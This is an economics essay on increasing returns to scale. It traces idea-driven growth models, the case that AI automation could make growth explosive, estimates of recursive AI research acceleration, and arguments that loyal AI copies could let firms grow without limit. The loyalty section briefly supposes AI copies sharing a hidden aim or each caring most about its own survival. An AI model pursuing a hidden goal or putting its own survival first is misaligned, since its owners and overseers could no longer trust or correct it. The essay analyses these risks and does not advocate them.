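# Increasing returns to scale in arguments about explosive growth and AI concentration

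## What increasing returns to scale are and where they come from

Returns to scale describe how output responds when a firm, or a whole economy, multiplies all its inputs by the same factor. Returns are constant if doubling the inputs doubles output, diminishing if output less than doubles, and increasing if it more than doubles. Economists have argued since the eighteenth century about where increasing returns come from, and many theories of long-run growth now rely on them. Two arguments about advanced AI also rely on them. One is that growth will accelerate once machines can do human work, and the other is that AI will lift the limits on how large an organisation can usefully become.

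One formula is enough to show all the cases:

Y = A K^0.4 L^0.6

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, because the same number of workers have to run twice as many machines. This diminishing return to one input is compatible with constant returns to scale. Doubling capital and labour together multiplies output by 2^0.4 × 2^0.6, which is exactly 2. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic models, treats constant returns to capital and labour as the standard assumption. Doubling technology as well quadruples output, so returns to all three inputs together are increasing. If the exponents on capital and labour summed to only 0.9, say because land was scarce, doubling both inputs would multiply output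 by about 1.87, a case of diminishing returns to scale.

### The pin factory and the size of the market

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a workshop in which ten people made about 48,000 pins a day by dividing the work among them. Smith thought that one of them working alone could not have made twenty. Ten people working separately would therefore have made fewer than 200, so the gain came entirely from specialisation.

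The gains from specialization within a workshop run out. Once every operation has its own specialist, adding a second workshop only doubles the number of pins. A firm has economies of scale when its average cost falls as it produces more, often because of a fixed cost. A drug that costs $1 billion to develop carries $1,000 of development cost per pill if the company sells a million pills, and $1 if it sells a billion. Training an AI model is also a fixed cost. But economies of scale within firms do not imply increasing returns for the whole economy. If an economy doubles in size by adding a second copy of every firm, each firm stays the same size, so average costs don't change and output only doubles.

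In 1928 the American economist Allyn Young explained how an economy could have increasing returns without any of its firms growing large. Smith had already remarked that the size of the market limits the division of labour. A village that buys only a few pins a year can't support someone who does just one step of pin-making. Young added that the division of labour in turn enlarges the market. In printing, one of his examples, growing demand came to support separate trades in paper, ink, type and presses, each with tools that would never have paid for themselves in a small market. Print became cheaper, which increased demand again. These increasing returns arise across a network of firms, so one factory's accounts would not reveal them.

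### Why ideas do not have to be invented twice

Young gave no equation for this process. The formal theory that economists now use most, which Paul Romer set out in a 1990 paper, attributes increasing returns to a property of ideas. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time without using it up. While one farmer is ploughing a field, nobody else can plough it, but every farm on earth can use the same improved plough design. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, quotes Romer's example of iron oxide. A century earlier, people could use it only as a pigment. By 1990, they had better instructions for using the same raw material and were coating plastic tape with it to record video.

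Nonrivalry explains why the exponents on capital and labour should sum to one while returns overall are increasing. A replica of an economy would need its own factories and workers to produce the same output again, but it could use the steam engine without reinventing it. So doubling the rival inputs, capital and labour, is enough to double output, and any improvement in technology raises output further.

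Increasing returns from ideas are incompatible with perfect competition, where each input earns a share of income equal to its exponent. Capital would receive 40 percent and labour 60 percent, leaving nothing to pay for A. Romer concluded that firms will pay for research only if they can charge more than their costs of production, through a patent, secrecy or some other form of market power.

### Jones's objection and the research equation

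In Romer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that permanently doubles its researchers permanently doubles its rate of technical progress. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that growth had not followed this pattern. The number of researchers had risen enormously over the twentieth century, while growth in the United States had stayed flat or slowed.

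Jones proposed a more general equation:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × S^λ

The left side is the amount by which technology improves per year, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below one if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, c × A^(−b) × S^λ. This is Romer's model when b is zero and λ is one. If b is above zero, each advance increases the research effort needed to improve technology by another one percent.

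The returns to research, r, follow in two steps, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show. Suppose that technology grows at a steady rate. Then A^(−b) × S^λ must be constant, and that requires b times the growth rate of technology to equal λ times the growth rate of research effort. So

r = λ/b = growth of technology ÷ growth of research effort.

A permanent doubling of researchers now has a smaller effect than in Romer's model. Growth speeds up for a while and then falls back, leaving technology 2^r times as high as it would have been. Technology can keep growing forever only if research effort does too.

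The best-known evidence on the size of r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), which compares progress in many fields with the research that went into it. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper estimated that research effort across the American economy had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity, meaning the percentage growth of technology per researcher, had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, and slower growth of technology accounts for less than a factor of two.

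A faster fall in research productivity does not imply lower returns to research. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year for chips and about 5 percent for the economy, yet chips have by far the higher returns. Chip density was growing by some 35 percent a year, so research productivity fell by only 0.2 percent for each one percent of progress, compared with 3.4 percent in the whole economy. These two numbers are the estimates of b. With λ set to one, they give an r of 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes 0.32 from the published version, which is the figure most often used for the economy. At 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by 25 percent, and doubling technology takes almost nine times the research. At 5, doubling research effort multiplies chip density by 32.

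An economy can have increasing returns to scale even when r is well below one. If its capital and labour double, including the people and equipment in its laboratories, output doubles at once. In the long run, the extra research raises output by a further 25 percent, to two and a half times its original level.

The figure of 0.32 is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Bloom and colleagues measured research input by dividing research spending by graduates' wages rather than by counting researchers, and the OECD notes that this spending also buys equipment and materials. Technology is even harder to measure, because statisticians infer it from the growth that other inputs don't explain. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of technology growth in China since 1978, one of 3.6 percent a year and one of roughly zero, which differ mainly because they use different data series for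 Chinese output. They also report that in many fields, no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research input makes no difference. This reflects poor data and doesn't show that research is useless, but it leaves a wide range of plausible values around 0.32.

### Kremer's loop

If more people produce more ideas, and more ideas can support more people, the process feeds on itself. Michael Kremer made this into a model of nearly all of human history in 1993. In outline it goes like this:

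1. The amount of food a society can grow depends on its technology, its workers and a fixed supply of land.
2. Whenever food becomes more plentiful, more children survive, until income per person is back near subsistence. The level of technology therefore sets the size of the population.
3. Each person has some small chance of a useful idea, and because ideas are nonrival everyone can adopt it. Twice the people means technology improves twice as fast.
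4. Faster improvement in technology means faster growth in population. So a population twice the size grows at twice the percentage rate.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and doubling time, but in Kremer's loop the doubling time shrinks. A population that starts out growing 0.1 percent a year takes 500 years to double. By then its growth rate is 0.2 percent, so the next doubling takes 250 years, the one after that 125, and so on. These intervals add up to 1,000 years, at which point the equation gives an infinite population. This is called hyperbolic growth.

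The loop accelerates even if ideas get harder to find, as long as r is larger than the exponent on land, the one input nobody can increase. With r at 0.32, the loop barely accelerates if land's exponent is 0.3 and doesn't accelerate if it is 0.4.

Roodman gives a more modern illustration in which people invest output in everything, including technology. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. The first generation's investment adds one unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output goes from 1 to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. If technology had stayed at its starting level, output would have grown exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. The example is generous in assuming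 that a unit of technology takes no more investment than a unit of machinery, however advanced the economy already is, but it shows that the acceleration comes from investing output in technology.

The most famous forecast from this mathematics was that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made it in 1960 by fitting a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of past population. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and allowed an error of five and a half years either way, but they meant the curve seriously. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the curve required the population to double about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. A historian whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed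 for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* said the curve stayed fairly accurate until around 1993. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the forecast failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

That choice broke the loop at step 2. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the change in the leading economies to about 1880. Until then, labour was an accumulable input because more output led to more people. Afterwards, richer societies had smaller families, and only capital and technology still grew with investment. Returns to those two alone are not increasing. With capital's exponent at 0.4 and r at 0.32, doubling both the capital stock and research effort with the production workforce fixed multiplies output by 2^0.72, or about 1.65. Each round of investment then yields proportionally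 less than the last, and the feedback fades unless something outside it keeps growing.

Davidson says one should expect steady growth in that situation. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady rate of about 2 percent a year since 1900, as a growing number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of the problems they work on. Erdil and Besiroglu count it in the theory's favour that the same equations account for both the ancient acceleration of growth and the lack of acceleration in modern times. The equations also suggest a gloomier future, because the number of researchers should grow more slowly as population growth slows. Davidson considers long stagnation highly plausible, at least if no substitute for human labour turns up.

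### How good is the evidence from history?

All this assumes that growth accelerated over the long run. Roodman tested the idea on estimates of gross world product, the output of the whole world, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, calculated as four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends at about $74 trillion. In Roodman's model, random shocks such as plagues and wars also affect later growth. In the version that fits best, a doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half, whereas in Kremer's model it doubles the growth rate. Output still reaches infinity, at a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman does not believe this will happen and takes it as a sign that the equation leaves something out, perhaps natural resources or the time that innovations take to spread.

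Actual output mostly stays near the middle of the range that the model generates, with two exceptions. In 1820, 1870 and 1913, output was higher than in at least nine out of ten of the paths projected from earlier data. Three such results in a row are hard to attribute to chance, and they suggest that the Industrial Revolution was more of a break than a smooth curve allows. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model implies.

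In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) took that point much further, arguing that the figures for early history are too unreliable to support any curve. Kremer's population numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC appear to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel also examined better-grounded archaeological series, which fit steady acceleration somewhat poorly. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump explains that at least as well as a trend running back to the first farmers. Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from recent data, which is unsurprising because the model only narrowly meets the condition on r and land.

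The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying under Garfinkel's post, accepted much of the criticism of the data. If the estimate of world population in AD 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent speed-up after that date could vanish. But Christiano denied that this favours separate jumps. The main rival is Robin Hanson's model, which divides history into three eras of constant exponential growth. Christiano argued that it needs more free parameters and fits badly after 1500, the only period with decent data. In the same discussion, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested Kremer's strong version, in which growth is proportional to size, although any positive effect of size on growth is enough to produce a hyperbola. But Roodman also called the data very bad and thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, possibly all of them in the past.

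Garfinkel has the stronger case on the data. Nobody can tell a smooth acceleration from two or three steps using population figures that may be wrong by half, and the date of 2047 deserves no weight as a forecast. This criticism does less damage to the case for the feedback loop, which never rested on the curve alone. Ideas are nonrival almost by definition, and evidence from outside these datasets supports the claim that families once grew with the food supply. The weakest part of the case is r, because economists have measured it only for about the last century, and Kremer's explanation depends on its value over the hundred centuries before that.

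## Whether AI that replaces labour would make growth explosive

Kremer's loop stopped working when extra output no longer led to extra people. Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could restart it, and Erdil and Besiroglu made much the same case two years later. As a chain of premises it goes like this:

1. Returns to all inputs together are increasing, because ideas are nonrival.
2. Labour is now the one major input that investment does not build up, which has kept growth steady.
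3. AI that could do any human job would make labour accumulable. An employer who wanted twice the workforce would buy twice as many chips and robots.
4. Investment would then raise every input, so growth would accelerate until something else became scarce.

With the earlier exponents and returns to research, doubling everything that investment can build up would then multiply output by 2.5 instead of 1.65, so each round of investment would yield proportionally more than the last.

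Explosive growth means more than 30 percent a year, a pace at which the world economy doubles in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the claim that AI that replaces labour would cause such growth. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but still did not place high confidence in the claim. Robin Hanson modelled an economy with this kind of AI in 2001. Trammell and Korinek conclude from his model that machines that can do all work would eventually become profitable as wages rose, however expensive they were at first.

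### Fast growth without increasing returns

Growth could become very fast even if returns to scale were constant. For example, robots might do all the work in an economy, including making more robots. Each robot might cost $100,000 and produce goods worth $50,000 a year. If the owners spend 70 percent of that on more robots, and one robot in twenty wears out each year, the number of robots and total output both grow by 30 percent a year. Doubling the number of robots exactly doubles output, so the growth rate stays constant. Growth is fast because the robot workforce doubles in less than three years, while a human workforce takes decades to double.

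Growth accelerates only if robots improve as well as multiply. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek describe, the growth rate depends on how many robots one robot can build in a year. If research keeps raising that number, the stock of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second. This acceleration requires increasing returns, whereas growth at a constant rate does not.

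Acceleration on its own starts slowly. If an economy grows at 3 percent, labour becomes accumulable with the exponents above, and the share of output invested stays the same, growth would take about 120 years to reach 30 percent, even if research raised productivity immediately. So anyone who expects explosive growth soon after full automation must believe either that machine workers will be cheap and quick to build or that returns to research will be far above 0.32.

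Land and minerals are the obvious inputs that robots can't double. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5 percent of income and do not find that share rising appreciably. If machines earned the other 95 percent, there would be slightly diminishing returns to the inputs that investment can build, so steady technical progress would no longer make growth accelerate forever. Growth would still be far faster than now. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. With a resource share of 5 percent, these rounds add up to a 20 percent rise in output (1/0.05). When capital's share is a third, the same improvement raises output by 1.5 percent.

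If machines also did the research, growth would accelerate even though the supply of land is fixed. Growth could face a harder limit if the economy could no longer substitute machines for materials at all. But resources would have to become much more expensive before that happened, and people currently use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface.

### How much automation is enough

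Full replacement of human labour is a strong assumption. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek work out what partial automation would do. In their simple model, growth is hyperbolic if

b(1−a)(1−fY) < g + fA(1−g)

Here b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, a and g are capital's shares in production and research, and fY and fA are the fractions of production and research tasks that machines have taken over from people.

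When technology improves by 1 percent, output rises, and part of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output further. Capital ends up higher by 1/[(1−a)(1−fY)] percent, which is larger when production depends less on people. Some of this capital goes into laboratories and speeds up research, by an amount that depends on how much of the research capital can do. This speed-up is the right-hand side of the inequality. The same 1 percent improvement also makes further progress b percent harder. Growth accelerates if the speed-up is greater than b percent.

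With returns to research of 0.32, b is about 3.1. If labour's share of production is 0.6 and capital's share of research is 0.1, the left side is 1.86 and the right side is 0.1 when nothing is automated, so growth does not accelerate. Automating all research raises the right side only to 1, which is still below 1.86, so it would not produce hyperbolic growth in this model if farms, factories and offices still needed people as much as before. Automating production alone would produce it only if more than about 95 percent of production were automated. If automation advances equally in production and research, the threshold is about 64 percent.

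These results are sensitive to b. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that returns to research would have been about 0.6 if the growing research workforce had not drawn in less able people. AI developers could avoid this drop in ability by running more copies of their best model. At 0.6, the left side falls to 1, and automating research alone is just enough to reach the threshold.

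The fuller model by Davidson and colleagues treats software research and chip research separately. Better chips and better software both increase the machine labour available to every other activity, including further research on both. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A matrix records how strongly each accumulable input speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is greater than one.

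Adding these loops lowers the threshold from 64 percent to 13 percent of tasks automated in every part of the economy, because progress in chips and software has responded much more strongly to research effort than progress in the economy as a whole has. Fully automating software research alone puts the economy at the threshold. If 5 percent of tasks everywhere else are also automated, the equation reaches infinity in about six years. Like Roodman's 2047, this figure is not a forecast.

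The simple formula also rests on the generous assumption that automation shrinks labour's exponent in proportion to the tasks that machines take over. This is true only if the remaining tasks don't limit how far the economy can grow. The bottleneck objection, discussed below, is that they do.

### Could software research sustain itself?

A software intelligence explosion would be a loop confined to AI development, so it would not need new factories. AI systems would improve the algorithms, and better algorithms would let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, which would improve the algorithms again. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of virtual researchers. Progress accelerates if doubling the researchers eventually more than doubles efficiency again, which happens when r for software is above one.

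Trammell and Korinek report Eth and Davidson's estimate that r, the eventual percentage gain in technology from 1% more research effort, is above 1 for AI software. The computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly. AI could also greatly increase the supply of researchers. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and five more years at the same rate would bring it to 640 million. If all of them worked on research, total effort would be about 65 times what humans supply now. Even with an r of 0.32, that would eventually almost quadruple the level of technology.

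Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop already sustains itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even when human labour and computing power stay fixed, and they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise effective research effort enough to produce another 1 percent improvement. On the estimates they use, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year, so r is one and another 1 percent improvement requires 1 percent more effort. Each index point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

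Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and faster coding speeds up only part of research. But 9 percent is an average, and each new model probably helped more than the one before, so the current figure could be higher.

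The threshold is no more certain. They list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent, and the conclusion would reverse. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than anyone has estimated, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

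METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers.

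A doubled pace doesn't contradict the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's staff and computing power were both growing while METR measured the company's progress, whereas the 15 percent threshold applies to a case where both stop growing. Below the threshold, a jump in research productivity causes a burst of progress that fades as the easier improvements run out, while above it each improvement leads to a larger one. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

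METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. METR's finding makes it more likely that the loop is now stronger than its two-year average of 9 percent, but it does not establish that the loop has crossed the threshold.

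Several things could still weaken it. Many algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs, so with a fixed stock of chips the gains might run out. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell and Korinek point out that if that is the main constraint, adding researchers can only push the growth rate towards a ceiling. They also note that an inventor profits only until someone makes a better product, so companies might stop paying for research if rivals overtook every invention within weeks.

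Even a software intelligence explosion might not produce equally rapid growth in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs require. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, in areas such as software and mathematics where a computer can check the answer. Progress elsewhere may depend on data that only factories, hospitals or customers can supply.

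### Bottlenecks

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did when it was written. Factory workers now produce far more per hour, and musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay or nobody would work as a musician. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Spending shifts in the same way towards every activity in which productivity grows slowly, and these activities increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

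Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), and Charles Jones returns to it in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In these models, output requires many different tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. At an elasticity of one half, when a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, its relative use rises by only about 5 percent.

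Suppose that tasks making up half of all costs become free, and that the elasticity is one half. Output is then

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/X + 0.5/Z)

where X is the amount of the automated tasks and Z the amount of the rest. Both start at 1, and so does output. When X becomes infinite, its term disappears and output is 1 ÷ 0.5, which is 2. Unlimited supplies of half of what the economy needs only double what it produces. If the people who used to do the automated half move over to the other half, Z doubles as well and output quadruples. That is a better result, but it is still a limit.

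The objection is strong against partial automation but much weaker against automation that keeps going. Shrinking the human part of the work to a tenth raises the limit to 10 times the original output, or to 100 times if displaced workers can all move to the remaining tasks. A tenfold rise within eight years would mean average growth of 33 percent a year, so growth could be explosive for a while without being hyperbolic. For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu count rapid automation over a short period as a separate route to explosive growth.

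Growth therefore depends on how fast tasks are automated. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the task model, again with an elasticity of one half and plenty of capital, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year produces growth of about 2 percent, close to what rich countries have had for a century. Automating one eighth of them each year produces growth of about 31 percent. Trammell and Korinek also cite work by Korinek and Suh showing that if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital, labour stops being the bottleneck. There would then be too few machines to do all the work that machines could do, so people and machines would work side by side on the same tasks.

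Defenders of the bottleneck view reply that the economy keeps creating new tasks for people. It has so far, with jobs such as web developer and data scientist. But people do new jobs with the same mental and physical abilities they used in old ones, so a machine with all those abilities could do the new jobs too. New tasks can therefore delay full automation, but they don't rule it out.

So far there is little sign that the delay is ending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. William Nordhaus's test for an approaching singularity, based on signs such as rising growth and a rapidly increasing share of computers in the capital stock, was still negative when one of Trammell and Korinek extended it to 2025. These figures are weaker evidence against a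 boom that starts in research, since AI could transform laboratories for some time before national output changed much. They do suggest that there are real bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Some bottlenecks are political. Local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### From 4 percent to 15 percent

Economists who accept that AI will be very capable still disagree widely about growth. Moll and Imas (2026) expect growth of 4 to 5 percent. The most extreme of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), reaches 15 percent. In Epoch AI's GATE model, which Trammell and Korinek describe as partly speculative, AI takes over nearly all research within several years and rapid growth follows.

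In the task model, two assumptions can account for a gap this large. The first is how quickly automation reduces the work that only people can do. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, growth of 4 to 5 percent corresponds to automating a little over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, about twice the pace that matches past growth, while growth of 15 percent requires automating nearly 7 percent. The second is how easily cheap machine work can substitute for the remaining human work. If the elasticity were three quarters, automating 3.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year would be enough for 15 percent growth.

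Economists have much better evidence for the first assumption than for the second, at least for the past. Nobody has measured how easily an economy can substitute away from human labour when machine labour is almost free, because no economy has had machine labour that cheap. Growth in the most extreme of these scenarios is also only half of the 30 percent that defines explosive growth. Reaching 30 percent from there, at an elasticity of one half, would require machines to take over an eighth of the remaining work every year, including care, construction and negotiation, which are likely to be among the last jobs left.

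## Whether AI lets organisations grow without limit

An economy growing by 30 percent a year could still consist of millions of small firms. The argument that AI would concentrate it in a few firms starts from an older puzzle about why firms stop growing. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm does not produce everything if managers can organise work more cheaply than markets do.

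Coase answered by comparing the cost of buying on the market with the cost of organising work inside a firm. Buying on the market means finding out prices and negotiating a contract each time. A firm avoids much of this by hiring people who agree to follow instructions within certain limits. But Coase expected the cost of organising work inside the firm to rise as the firm took on more tasks, because the tasks become more varied and spread out and managers make more mistakes. A firm therefore expands until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market.

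Suppose buying a task on the market costs $1,000 in searching and negotiating, on top of the price of the work. Managing the first task inside the firm costs $10, the second $20, and so on. The firm will take on 100 tasks, since managing one more would cost $1,010. A technology that halves every management cost lets the firm grow to 200 tasks. The limit disappears only if the cost of managing another task stays below $1,000 however many tasks the firm takes on. So AI could make organisations much larger without letting them grow forever.

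### The argument from loyal parts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI would weaken a major cause of these rising costs. The argument has five steps:

1. Size brings advantages, such as spreading a fixed cost over more output.
2. In human organisations, bureaucracy and agency costs offset these advantages. Agency costs are the losses that arise because members have aims of their own, so that someone has to monitor and motivate them.
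3. The parts of an AI system need not have aims that differ from those of the whole.
4. An organisation made of such parts would avoid much of the offset and could keep growing where a human one would stall.
5. Larger integrated organisations would then win against smaller ones, perhaps until only a singleton remained.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The term covers a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. But a singleton could contain millions of competing firms, so even if Bostrom is right, it does not follow that one organisation will do all the work.

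Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) had already described how an organisation might obtain such loyal members using emulations, meaning software that reproduces the behaviour of a particular human brain. An employer would save a copy of a worker in peak condition, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman suggested that this might multiply output severalfold, because no copy would ever be tired or bored. The copies would also stay loyal, because the employer could test the saved version exhaustively and no copy would run long enough for its values to change. Groups of emulations that accepted deletion for the group's sake, which Shulman called superorganisms, would outbid more self-interested emulations for computing power.

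In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) applied similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If all of a company's workers are copies of one AGI, and each tries to do what the chief executive wants, nobody hides bad news from the boss and the company needs no auditors. Dai concluded that such companies could grow far larger than today's. Output might be highest if copies of one AGI ran the whole economy.

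Some of the gain would come from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one monopoly makes engines for $20 each and another turns them into pumps at no further cost. At $100 nobody buys a pump, and every dollar off the price brings in one more buyer. The engine maker earns most by charging $60. The pump maker adds its own margin and charges $80, so 20 people buy. If the two merge, they earn most by selling the pump for $60, and 40 people buy. Their joint profit rises from $1,200 to $1,600, and customers pay less. Human companies can merge for the same reason, but Dai argues that the cost of coordinating more people eventually cancels the gain.

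### Whether copies would stay loyal

Two copies of the same mind may have conflicting interests even though their values are identical, for example if each cares most about its own survival. The argument therefore works only if the copies have certain values, such as devotion to the group or to one owner. Dai assumes that developers will know how to give an AGI such values. If they don't, the owner still has an agency problem, and the copies may all share the same hidden aim.

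Copies that start out loyal may also drift apart as they gain experience. Shulman's remedy is to keep resetting them, but the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Shulman On Superorgs* that resets delete what the copies have learned. A copy that has spent a year learning how one hospital works would lose the knowledge that makes it valuable. There may be no easy way to merge what thousands of copies have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist. Dai accepts this problem for emulations but thinks that copies of an AGI could specialise and keep the same goals. Current language models give this some support, because a company can give a copy the documents for a particular job without altering the model. It's much less clear that goals would stay the same over years of specialised work.

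Hanson also pointed out that loyalty has always been strongest in small groups, stronger in a team than in a firm and stronger in a firm than in a nation. He inferred from this that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's but far smaller than a civilisation. The historical pattern is only weak evidence about copies, because no human organisation has been able to duplicate its most trusted employee.

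### Costs that loyalty does not remove

Even perfectly loyal workers have to tell one another what they know. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Dai's post, recalled that working in large companies had been difficult because the plan was too big and complicated to understand, not because people had conflicting aims. Dai answered with Hanson's idea that the giant firm could run each division like a separate company, with head office stepping in only where coordination was clearly worthwhile. Shah replied that separate companies compete and the bad ones fail, whereas if each division is the only supplier in its field, head office has no other supplier to use when a division is inefficient. But he guessed that this effect was small, and came to agree that conflicting aims cause most of the waste in large organisations.

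Shah may have conceded too much. Dai points out that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and treats this as a warning about predicting the future from theory. In the 2005 paper, Bostrom describes the danger of such a mistake for a whole world. A country with a ruinous economic system falls behind its neighbours, loses people to them and can copy what they do better. A singleton would have no neighbours to compare itself with or copy. It could preserve some variety inside itself, as Bostrom suggests, but only if it kept funding experiments that looked wasteful.

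Identical workers also make the same mistakes. If ten independent firms each have a 5 percent chance of making a ruinous mistake in a given year, the chance that all ten make one is about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on copies of one AI with a blind spot, that chance could be close to 5 percent.

AI may weaken another old limit on size, which is that people at the centre know too little. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could gather everything that people on the spot know about their own circumstances. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI turns much of this know-how into data that a head office can store and copy. In their model, a café manager who owns the café works harder at learning the neighbourhood's tastes, because that knowledge still pays if the manager falls out with the chain. As long as only the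 manager can hold the knowledge, it's more efficient for the manager to own the café. Once head office can hold it, central ownership is certain to be better if

m > 1 + 3s

Here m is the factor by which joint control of several cafés raises the value of extra effort. The share of that value, before that gain, that a manager could realise without the chain is s. If s is 20 percent, joint control must raise the value of extra effort by more than 60 percent to meet the condition. If s is zero, any gain is enough.

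Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries. They consider early evidence largely consistent with this, although the studies they cite concern older information technology. The prediction also depends on who gets the knowledge. AI can give a chain's head office what its café managers know, but it can also give an independent café forecasting that only large chains could once afford.

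### Cheaper contracts and specialised systems

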